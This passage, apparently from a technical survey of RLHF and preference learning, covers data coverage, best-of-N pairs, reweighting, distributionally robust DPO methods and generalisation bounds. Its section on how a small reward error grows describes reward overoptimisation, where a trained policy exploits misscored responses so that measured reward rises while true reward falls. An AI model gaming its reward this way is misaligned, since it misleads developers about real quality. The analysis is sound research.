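Large margins are also hard to estimate, because when one response almost always wins, the results give little information about the exact size of the margin. The constant $c_B$ in the theorem reflects this, falling from 0.105 at $B=1$ to 0.000045 at $B=5$.

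### Four real datasets

To test on real preferences, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward head on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP consists of Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested every model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a strong reward model had relabelled, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

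| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but gives higher accuracy than both safety datasets, and it is much better connected to the test distribution than they are. UltraFeedback is less well connected than SHP but has larger margins and gives the best accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good generalisation needs both high connectivity and large margins.

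The differences in accuracy are far larger than the variation between seeds, except between the two safety datasets. But four datasets are too few to establish what caused these differences. The correlation between connectivity and accuracy is 0.64, and with four points, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 36% of the time. The datasets also differ in their prompts, label quality and annotators, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test set. The accuracy bound depends on the squared margin times connectivity. This product is slightly higher for SHP than for UltraFeedback, although SHP's accuracy was 3.8 points lower.

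The connectivity figures are puzzling. The denominator in this test is the squared disagreement on test pairs, so connectivity is exactly 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's figure is 0.0009. Perhaps sampling error dominates the smallest of about 4,000 eigenvalues, or the calculation left out the rescaling by the test distribution. A better test would keep the prompts and labeller fixed and vary only which pairs the labeller sees.

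### Best-of-N data

Best-of-$N$ sampling is a common case in which developers choose the pairs, and the trade-off is easy to calculate. Take the earlier example of four equally likely responses, A to D from best to worst, with the best of $N$ samples as the winner. If the loser is a fresh, independent sample, Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Write $F(y)$ for the probability that a random response is no better than $y$, which here is 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In their paper on this kind of data, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the target margin between two responses is

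$$N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}+\text{a term that stays bounded as }N\text{ grows}.$$

The next table applies this to C and D and adds the connectivity for two ways of choosing the loser, with free scores and a uniform test distribution.

| $N$ | Target margin of C over D, independent loser | Share of comparisons between C and D, independent loser | Connectivity, independent loser | Connectivity, worst candidate as loser |
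|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 8.3% | 1.92 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 2.1% | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| 8 | 5.54 | 0.13% | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 11.09 | 0.0005% | 1.33 | 0.04 |

As $N$ grows, the margin of C over D becomes very large, but the data almost never compare the two. Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small in $N$. That fits the last column, where the comparisons concentrate on the pair A and D. With an independent loser, connectivity levels off at 1.33 because the data still compare A with everything else. The paper's upper bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink with $N$.

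C and D are still hard to rank from these data. At $N=16$, A beats C with log-odds of 11 and D with log-odds of 22, so A would almost certainly win every time in 10,000 comparisons. This difficulty comes more from the constant $c_B$ than from connectivity.

The trade-off suggests using a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when they are plentiful. In simulations with an independent loser, large $N$ gave higher accuracy on small datasets. From 8,192 triples onwards, $N=2$ did at least as well, and at 131,072 it beat $N=8$ by up to 10 points. On UltraFeedback prompts with a random other candidate as the loser, 2,048 triples with $N=16$ matched 8,192 triples with $N=2$, but required generating twice as many responses. On larger UltraFeedback datasets, small $N$ matched large $N$ but never beat it.

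Developers can also change which responses they sample. The formula implies that the margin between two responses grows faster when more of the sampled responses lie between them in quality. For safety data, Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend keeping plenty of mediocre responses, which lie between the harmful and the acceptable ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, sampling more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. The evidence from UltraFeedback was weaker.

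### When the choice of pairs changes the target

So far the choice of pairs has affected how quickly a model learns the right scores. When Bradley-Terry fails, that choice also affects which scores the model learns from unlimited data. In the earlier population, 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data include all pairs equally often, the fitted scores put B first. If the data leave out the pair B and C, A comes first because it beats each of its opponents 60% of the time. The order can change like this only when the triangle-curl is above zero.

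Practical best-of-$N$ datasets have a similar problem. Developers usually choose the loser from the same $N$ candidates as the winner, taking either a random one or the worst, so if the judge makes no errors, no finite scores fit the data exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that both methods minimise the same loss, which falls as the better response's margin grows in any pair, and differ only in how often each pair appears. When the model class limits the scores, these frequencies help determine which margins training widens most.

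They also prove that the learned margins approach those for an independent loser as $N$ grows. The mean squared difference is at most a constant divided by $N-1$ for a random loser and shrinks geometrically for the worst one. However, the theorem averages over the pairs in the best-of-$N$ data, so it only loosely limits the error on a pair such as C and D, which has hardly any weight in that average.

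### Reweighting the comparisons

New comparisons are the most direct remedy for poor coverage, but developers can also reweight the ones they have. Ackermann and colleagues do this for a reward model that learned from the reference policy's responses and now has to score those of a later policy $\pi$. If $\pi$ had written both responses, the probability of a triple would change by the factor

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

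The probability of the prompt and the preference probability are the same for both policies, so they cancel. The reweighted training loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big),$$

where $m_i$ is the model's margin on triple $i$. For a fixed model, the expected value of this loss equals its risk on pairs written by $\pi$, because multiplying each triple's old probability by $w$ gives its new one. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided the reference policy can produce every response that $\pi$ can.

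Large weights make the reweighted estimate noisy. Suppose the reference policy writes short answers 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time, and $\pi$ reverses these shares without changing anything else. A pair of short answers then has weight 1/16, a mixed pair has weight 1, and a pair of long answers has weight 16. Long pairs make up only 4% of the data but 64% of the total weight. The effective sample size is roughly $n$ divided by the average squared weight. That average is 10.6 here, so 10,000 triples give an effective sample size of about 950.

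For real text the weights are far more extreme, because they multiply over tokens. If the squared probability ratio averages 1.01 per token, independently across tokens, two 100-token responses have an average squared weight of 7.3. With an average of 1.05 per token, the average squared weight is about 17,000, and 10,000 triples have an effective sample size of less than one. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues multiplies both the complexity term and the confidence term by the largest possible weight $W$, so the same guarantee requires $W^2$ times as much data.

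When Bradley-Terry holds and the model class contains the true score, reweighting doesn't change the target. Reweighting is useful mainly when the model is too limited to fit the preferences everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues used a reward model with only four hidden units in a toy problem where each response was a point in a plane. Ordinary PPO stalled, but alternating between policy training and reweighted reward training produced a nearly optimal policy after three rounds.

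With language models, they had to flatten the weights heavily to control the variance. They first replaced the reference probability in the denominator with a mixture that capped the ratio at 10, then raised each weight to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was then 1.002, and a pair whose probability had fallen by a factor of $e^{100}$ still had a weight of 0.90. Weights this close to 1 bring back most of the bias that the method was meant to remove.

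The policies nevertheless improved. Ackermann and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model that had labelled the training pairs scored the policy's response above the dataset's. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, the win rate averaged 62.9% with PPO and 73.6% with three rounds of their method, over three seeds. Their method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning in five other combinations of model and task, with one seed each. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

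Part of this gain comes from two other changes. After each round, the method resets the value function (PPO's running estimate of expected reward) and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. A single-seed experiment on the summaries tested these changes separately.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
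| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone produced about two thirds of the total improvement. The rest could come from the weights or from retraining the reward model, and the experiments don't include a run that retrained it with equal weights. Raising the power from 0.001 to 0.03 made the weights less equal, but the win rate showed no clear trend, varying between 70.0% and 74.4%.

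## Training against every distribution near the sample

Reweighting the comparisons towards a later policy requires a known target. Developers often don't know how future comparisons will differ from the ones they collected. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) guards against a whole set of possibilities by minimising the worst average loss under any distribution $Q$ within a radius $\rho$ of the empirical one:

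$$\min_f\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P_n)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(f,z)\big].$$

The set of allowed distributions is called the ambiguity set, or ball. If it contains $P$, the worst-case loss is at least the population risk. A radius of zero gives ordinary training. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the method with robust control, which similarly guards against errors in a model of how a system changes.

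### Reweighting triples or moving them

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this to DPO with two kinds of ball. Their method KLDPO uses the KL divergence. If $Q$ puts weight $q_i$ on the $i$-th triple, the ball requires

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_n)=\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\log(nq_i)\le\rho.$$

The divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to a triple that isn't on the list, so a KL ball can only reweight the triples already seen. For free-form text, the ball never contains $P$, however large its radius. A model with zero loss on every listed triple also has zero worst-case loss over the ball, so training against the worst case does not stop a flexible model from memorising the list.

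Their other method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It needs a distance $d$ between triples:

$$W_2(Q,P_n)=\Big(\min\,\mathbb E\big[d(z,z')^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws $z$ from $Q$ with draws $z'$ from $P_n$. Moving 1% of the probability by a distance of 2 costs $\sqrt{0.01\times4}=0.2$. The destination can be a triple nobody collected, but the choice of $d$ decides which unseen triples count as close. Adding "not" to a prompt changes one word and may reverse which answer is better. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a limitation, since the chosen distance may not match what people find similar.

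### Reweighting five losses

Xu and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to find the worst distribution in a KL ball. Its weights are

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ falls as the radius grows. Take five triples with margins of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, whose losses are 0.127, 0.313, 0.693, 1.313 and 2.127.

| Temperature | Weights, from lowest loss to highest | Worst-case loss | Radius |
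|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary training) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.915 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.25 | 1.025 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.12, 0.22, 0.51 | 1.486 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.15, 0.77 | 1.876 | 0.846 |

The triple with the highest loss may be a kind of comparison that the model has not learned well, in which case the extra weight is useful. But if the triple is mislabelled, half of the weight at $\tau=1$ goes to an error.

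KLDPO fixes $\tau$ instead of $\rho$ and computes the weights within each training batch. All DPO losses are equal at the start of training, so the weights are too, and the effective radius grows only as the losses spread out.

The formula also shows what happens to a pair on which judges disagree. If a share $\eta$ of its labels favour the first response, the reweighted gradients balance when

$$m=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

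Setting $\tau=1$ halves the usual margin. A unanimous pair still has no finite optimum, so the bad response's score goes to infinity in the earlier example with one wrong label in 1,001.

### Penalising sensitivity to the text

For a small Wasserstein ball, the worst case moves each triple slightly in the direction that raises its loss fastest. Xu and colleagues therefore approximate the worst-case loss by adding a penalty on the gradient:

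$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\big\|^2}.$$

The theorem behind this step applies to radii that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. In a linear reward model with weight vector $w$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two responses' representations has length $\sigma(-m)\|w\|$, so the penalty favours smaller weights. If $\|w\|=1$, the root mean square of this length over the five triples above is 0.574, and a radius of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.915 to 0.972.

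Tokens are discrete, so WDPO takes gradients with respect to their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model. A slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any actual text. The implementation also drops the square root from the penalty on the grounds that $\sqrt x<x$, but this holds only for $x$ above 1. When gradients are small, the simplified penalty is therefore smaller than the original.

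### What the finite-sample guarantee covers

The guarantee for WDPO assumes log-linear policies, with $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$, features $\psi$ of length at most 1 and parameters $\theta$ of length at most $B$. It also assumes that, for every distribution in the ball, the covariance matrix of the feature differences has no eigenvalue below some $\lambda>0$. This limits the radius, because a large enough ball includes distributions in which the two responses have identical features. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the worst-case loss around $P_n$ and $\theta^\circ$ the worst-case loss around $P$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

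$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\circ\|^2\le\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $K=\log(1+e^{4\beta B})$ and $\gamma=\beta^2\sigma(4\beta B)\sigma(-4\beta B)$. The distance shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this difference. They prove the same rate for KLDPO.

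The constants are large. Two independent responses have an average squared feature difference of at most 2, so $\lambda$ is at most 2/4,096 with 4,096 features. For $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$ and 95% confidence, the bound is then uninformative with fewer than about 1.1 trillion triples.

The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality to the trained parameters as if they had been chosen independently of the data. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) avoids this mistake for a related method by using Rademacher complexity. Its rate is still $n^{-1/4}$, with an added dependence on the number of features.

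Both theorems compare robust training on a sample with robust training on the population. They do not bound the loss of the resulting policy relative to the best policy for $P$, or for the distribution on which it will be used.

### Experiments with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the preferences shifted, while the two robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, stayed stable. All the models trained for 40 epochs, so part of DPO's decline may come from overfitting. In a second test, Llama-3.2-1B models learned from pairs of quality scores, and WDPO and KLDPO both beat DPO on five test scores, three of which were not used in training.

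The third test used general benchmarks. The team generated ten responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, as scored by a reward model.

| Model and method | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Hard mathematics | Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 48% | 8% | 35% |
| 1B, WDPO ($\rho=0.01$) | 52% | 9% | 34% |
| 1B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.05$) | 56% | 8% | 32% |
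| 3B, DPO | 55% | 8% | 36% |
| 3B, WDPO ($\rho=0.005$) | 62% | 6% | 36% |
| 3B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 74% | 19% | 35% |
| 8B, DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| 8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 75% | 22% | 36% |

KLDPO's largest gains seem to come more from avoiding damage done by DPO training than from adding new ability. After DPO training, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse at mathematics than the 1-billion-parameter one. Jian and Yang trained the same 8B starting model with ordinary DPO for one epoch on their own data, and it scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on hard mathematics, close to KLDPO's results here.

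A stronger pull towards the reference policy might explain much of this. With the $\beta=0.01$ used in these runs, DPO's optimum for a pair on which people's preferences split 70 to 30 changes the odds by a factor of $e^{85}$. With $\tau=0.005$, KLDPO's optimum changes them by a factor of 1.5, the same as DPO with $\beta=2$. All the Llama runs used the same $\beta$, so the experiments can't separate robustness to shifts from this simpler effect.

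### Robustness in the labels alone

Kim and colleagues leave prompts and responses fixed and allow only the preference probabilities to vary. Suppose a share $q$ of a pair's labels favour $y$, and the model gives $y$ a positive margin $m$. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$p\,\ell(m)+(1-p)\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+(1-p)\,m,$$

because $\ell(-m)-\ell(m)=m$. The worst $p$ is therefore the lowest one allowed. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows every $p$ with $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$, which adds the penalty

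$$m\,\min\big\{q,\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\}$$

to the ordinary loss. This formula is exact and costs almost nothing to compute. The next table shows its effect on the best margin when $\rho=0.1$.

| Share of labels favouring $y$ | Best margin, ordinary loss | Best margin, robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Any pair with a share between 35% and 65% gets a margin of zero. But pairs with a single label have a share of 0% or 100%, and for them the method is identical to DPO. It therefore offers no protection where the recorded share is least reliable. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the 100% with a slightly lower number, or taking $q$ from a reward model or an automated judge.

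Jian and Yang's version allows for errors in single labels. It lets up to a fraction $\rho$ of each recorded label's weight flip, which adds $\rho\max(m,0)$ to the loss and limits the optimal margin to $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, or 2.2 for $\rho=0.1$. In the example with one wrong label in 1,001, the best response gets 10% of the policy's probability at $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference, which is better than zero but worse than the 33% it had before training.

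Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with the training probabilities moved towards their opposites, as random flips would move them. The table gives the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the policy's response above the dataset's winner. DrDPO is an earlier robust method for noisy data.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
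| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

They write that their method performs best at every noise level on this kind of measure, but at 30% noise it did worse than both alternatives. At 60% noise, the labels favour the wrong response in most pairs, so a method can do better just by learning less from them.

They also trained a model to write reward functions for allocating calls in a maternal health programme. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. With no labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Robustness can't explain why DPO-PRO did so much better with noisy labels than with clean ones, so these results may be unstable.

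### Choosing the radius

For labels, sampling theory gives a radius. With $J$ independent votes on a pair, setting $\rho=3.84/J$ makes the ball an approximate 95% confidence interval. The health experiment used ten judgements per pair and $\rho=0.1$, which corresponds to one standard error, or about 68% confidence. A fixed $\rho$ penalises a 70% share from ten votes as much as the same share from 1,000 votes.

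A KL ball can contain the true proportions of a few broad categories. With six topics and 10,000 independent triples, a radius of about 0.00055 is enough for 95% confidence. If one topic's share later rises from 10% to 30%, however, the radius must be at least 0.154 to cover the change, about 280 times larger. More data from the original source would shrink the first radius but wouldn't help developers choose the second.

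Containing $P$ is much harder for whole triples. Turning $P$ into $P_n$ means moving every possible triple to one in the sample, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a new triple to its nearest neighbour in the sample. If the triples spread over $d$ dimensions, that distance shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, which is too slow to be useful when $d$ is in the thousands. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses total variation distance to guard against shifts in prompts. For free-form text, $P_n$ and $P$ are almost as far apart by that measure as two distributions can be.

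A ball can be useful without containing $P$. In the linear reward model, taking the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$, based on average rather than squared distance, adds $\rho\|w\|$ to the training loss. The generalisation gap is at most roughly a constant times $\|w\|/\sqrt n$, so a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough for the worst-case loss to bound the population risk. Robust training is then equivalent to an ordinary penalty on large weights. It protects against sampling error but not necessarily against a shift in the distribution.

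Xu and colleagues set the radius or temperature by hand in their experiments. Held-out comparisons from the original source are a poor basis for choosing a radius to handle a distribution shift, because the radius that scores best on them is the one that works best without a shift. To choose well, developers need some comparisons from the new population, which they could also add to the training data.

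### Does robustness become needless caution?

Kim and colleagues object that a ball over whole triples can put weight on prompts and responses that almost never occur, so training improves the model in irrelevant cases and makes it worse in common ones. Jian and Yang respond by keeping response pairs fixed and setting separate radii for the proportions of different groups, for prompts and for labels.

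They also tested WDPO on short emotional texts, with shifts in the mix of groups, the wording of prompts and the preferences. The table shows average accuracy for two small models.

| Test data | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, WDPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, WDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9% | 84.9% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| Groups | 81.8% | 82.7% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| Prompts | 83.2% | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
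| Preferences | 82.9% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 85.3% |
| All three | 82.6% | 84.2% | 87.4% | 86.7% |

WDPO lowered accuracy by one to two points on both models when there was no distribution shift. Under each shift, it raised accuracy by about as much on Qwen, but on Llama it gained nothing on average. It also made Qwen's performance without a shift more even across groups, raising accuracy on the worst group from 77.8% to 84.1%.

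The caution may be avoidable, since Jian and Yang's full method matched DPO on Qwen without a shift, at 87.0%, and reached 85.3% under all three shifts. But specifying the right ball may not have produced the gain. When preferences shifted, the version robust only to changes in prompts scored 85.0%, higher than the 83.3% scored by the version designed for changes in labels.

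## How the gap reaches the trained policy

On the two-stage route, an error that hardly affects the reward model's population risk can affect most of what the trained policy writes, because training changes the policy in whatever way raises its reward-model scores.

### Three samples

Two-stage training uses three separate samples.

| Sample | What developers use it for | What happens if it is too small |
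|---|---|---|
| Preference triples | Fitting the reward model | The scores are wrong |
| Training prompts | Representing the prompts users will write | The policy does better on these prompts than on new ones |
| The policy's own responses | Estimating the policy's average reward on each prompt | The estimates are noisy |

Generating responses takes only computing time, and the same can be true of prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports training policies on 137,000 prompts from Anthropic's dataset and 369,000 written by a language model, and finding both kinds about equally useful. Preference triples are harder to obtain because they need judges. Extra prompts and responses can't make up for a shortage of triples, since the same reward model, trained on those triples, scores every response.

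### How a small average error grows

Suppose 99% of the reference policy's responses have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them 1 because of a feature they share. The root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses is only 0.1. About 2% of random pairs include a misscored response, so a held-out test would barely detect the problem.

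With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a worthless response by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or 148, which raises its share from 1% to 60%. The measured reward rises from 0.505 to 0.80, while the true reward falls from 0.495 to 0.20.

The opposite error does much less harm. If the 1% were responses with a true reward of 1 and a score of 0, the policy would almost stop producing them, and its true reward would fall only from 0.505 to 0.500. Optimisation makes overestimated responses more common and underestimated ones rarer, so errors that cancel out across the reference policy's responses don't cancel out across the trained policy's.

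*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret. In the example, the regret relative to the best policy is at least 0.3.

Purely random errors also inflate the measured reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider scores that equal the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, selecting for a high score gives

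$$\text{true gain}=\text{measured gain}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average score of 3.62 and an average true reward of 2.90. Selecting from more responses still raises the average true reward in this model. It would fall only if the errors were of another kind, such as the large, systematic ones in the previous example.

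### Three parts of the policy's error

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He split the error in a policy's measured performance into three parts. Let the true reward $r^*$ and the learned reward $\hat r$ both lie between 0 and 1, and write $\ell$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of a response. Developers want a policy with a high average of $r^*-\beta\ell$ over all prompts and responses, but they compute the average of $\hat r-\beta\ell_\tau$ over $n_x$ prompts with $K$ responses each. Here $\ell_\tau$ is $\ell$ clipped to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which stops a few extreme responses from dominating the average.

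For a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, these two averages differ by at most

$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2n_x}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2n_xK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\mathcal C(\pi)\,\varepsilon}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]}_{\text{KL clipping}}.$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero, $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution, and $\mathcal C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient.

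With $\beta=0.1$ and clipping at $\tau=5$, the factor $1+2\beta\tau$ is 2. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each, at 95% confidence, the two square roots are 0.047 and 0.023, so the sampling error is at most 0.14. Writing one response to each of 4,000 prompts would lower this bound to 0.094 with the same number of responses. But processing each prompt also takes computing time. Tang and colleagues calculate that the best number of responses per prompt, $K$, is the ratio of the computing time for a prompt to that for a response, raised to the power 2/3. Four responses per prompt are therefore best if a prompt takes eight times as much computing time as a response.

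The clipping error does not shrink with more prompts or responses. Since the average log-ratio is the KL divergence, clipping understates the penalty by at least $\beta(\mathrm{KL}-\tau)$. For a policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference, this minimum is 0.5, half the range of the reward. A higher threshold reduces this error but increases the sampling error. Tang and colleagues find that their bound is lowest when developers clip a certain share of the responses, about 14% in this example.

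### The coverage coefficient

The reward shift is the change in the reward model's average error when the responses come from the trained policy instead of the distribution behind the preference data. Let $D_\pi$ be the distribution of prompts and responses under the policy, and $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ the one the reward model was fitted to. The coverage coefficient is

$$\mathcal C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D_{\mathrm{train}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

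The coefficient $\mathcal C(\pi)$ equals 1 when the two distributions are the same. The ratio in its definition is an importance weight for single responses, and the average error under $D_\pi$ equals the average under $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ of this ratio times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under $D_\pi$ is at most $\mathcal C(\pi)\,\varepsilon$. A reward model with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a policy with a coefficient of 3 therefore allow an average error of up to 0.3, however many prompts the developers use.

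The bound can be almost exact. In the example with 1% worthless responses, the trained policy has a coefficient of 6.01, so the error is at most 0.601. Its measured reward is in fact 0.600 too high.

For example, best-of-$N$ sampling, which chooses the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, has coefficient $\mathcal C=N/\sqrt{2N-1}$ if no two responses have the same score.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence from the reference | Coverage coefficient | Limit on the error for $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
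|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.51 | 0.15 |
| 17 | 1.89 | 2.96 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 7.09 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 22.4 | none, because it exceeds 1 |

If the preference data came from the reference policy on the same prompts, the coefficient for any policy is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is therefore uninformative once the divergence passes 4.6. The Anthropic team wrote that the divergence in its runs was typically below 100. At a divergence of 10, the coefficient is at least 148. A real reward model's errors are probably not as badly placed as in the worst case, but the theorem doesn't rule out the worst case.

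A change in the prompts also raises the coefficient. Tang and colleagues show that it is at most a coefficient for prompts multiplied by the largest response coefficient for any prompt. Suppose 10% of the prompts in the preference data are about programming, compared with 30% of the prompts the policy will face. The prompt coefficient is then 1.20. If the largest response coefficient is 2.5, the overall coefficient is at most 3.0.

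### A policy chosen on the same prompts

Training chooses the policy because it scores well on the sampled prompts, so the bound for a fixed policy doesn't apply. Tang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version, which replaces $\log(4/\alpha)$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)+\log(8/\alpha)$, where $\Pi$ and $Q$ are again the prior and the posterior. This version averages the reward shift and clipping terms over $Q$ but adds no complexity term to them.

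If developers use the 1,000 prompts only to pick the best of 20 existing checkpoints, the complexity is $\log20$ and the limit on the sampling error rises from 0.14 to 0.19. Training billions of weights on those prompts can raise the limit much further. A complexity of 10,000, for instance, would give a limit of 6.7, which is uninformative because the reward can't exceed 1. Tang and colleagues also derive a formula for a policy trained by stochastic gradient descent. It assumes that training ends near an optimum where the objective curves in every direction, which is rarely true of large networks.

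### Stability when the rewards are known

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic stability instead. A training method is uniformly stable if replacing any one item in its data hardly changes the trained model's performance on any other item. Such a method can't depend much on a single item, so its performance on the training data is close to its performance on new data.

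The items here are prompts rather than triples. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward of every response is available and is a weighted sum of known features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$. With the reward rescaled so that $\beta=1$, the policy has the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, which is optimal when $\theta=\theta^*$.

These assumptions make generalisation much easier, because the same $\theta^*$ is optimal for each prompt. A sample of prompts that involves every feature is enough to identify it exactly, and Li and colleagues prove that a large enough sample does so with high probability.

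They also consider samples that miss some features. Their feature coverage condition requires the feature vector of every prompt and response to lie in the span of the features seen in training, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n_x$. The trained policy's objective is then within order $n_x^{-1/2}$ of the best, ignoring logarithms, and this bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of features.

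This condition is strong because it covers every possible prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is about a topic that has its own feature. A sample of 1,000 prompts will miss the topic 90% of the time, and when it does, the remainder for that topic won't shrink at all. The constants are also large. With 1,000 prompts, 95% confidence, and features and true weights of length at most 1, the bound on the generalisation error is above 20 even leaving out an unspecified constant, although no two rewards can differ by more than 2.

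The bound has an extra term of order $T^{-1/4}$ for $T$ steps of gradient ascent, and of order $T^{-1/8}$ for $T$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. With 1,000 prompts, keeping this term from dominating would take about a million steps of gradient ascent or a trillion steps of stochastic gradient ascent. Simulations with 24 and 32 features followed the predicted rate in $n_x$.

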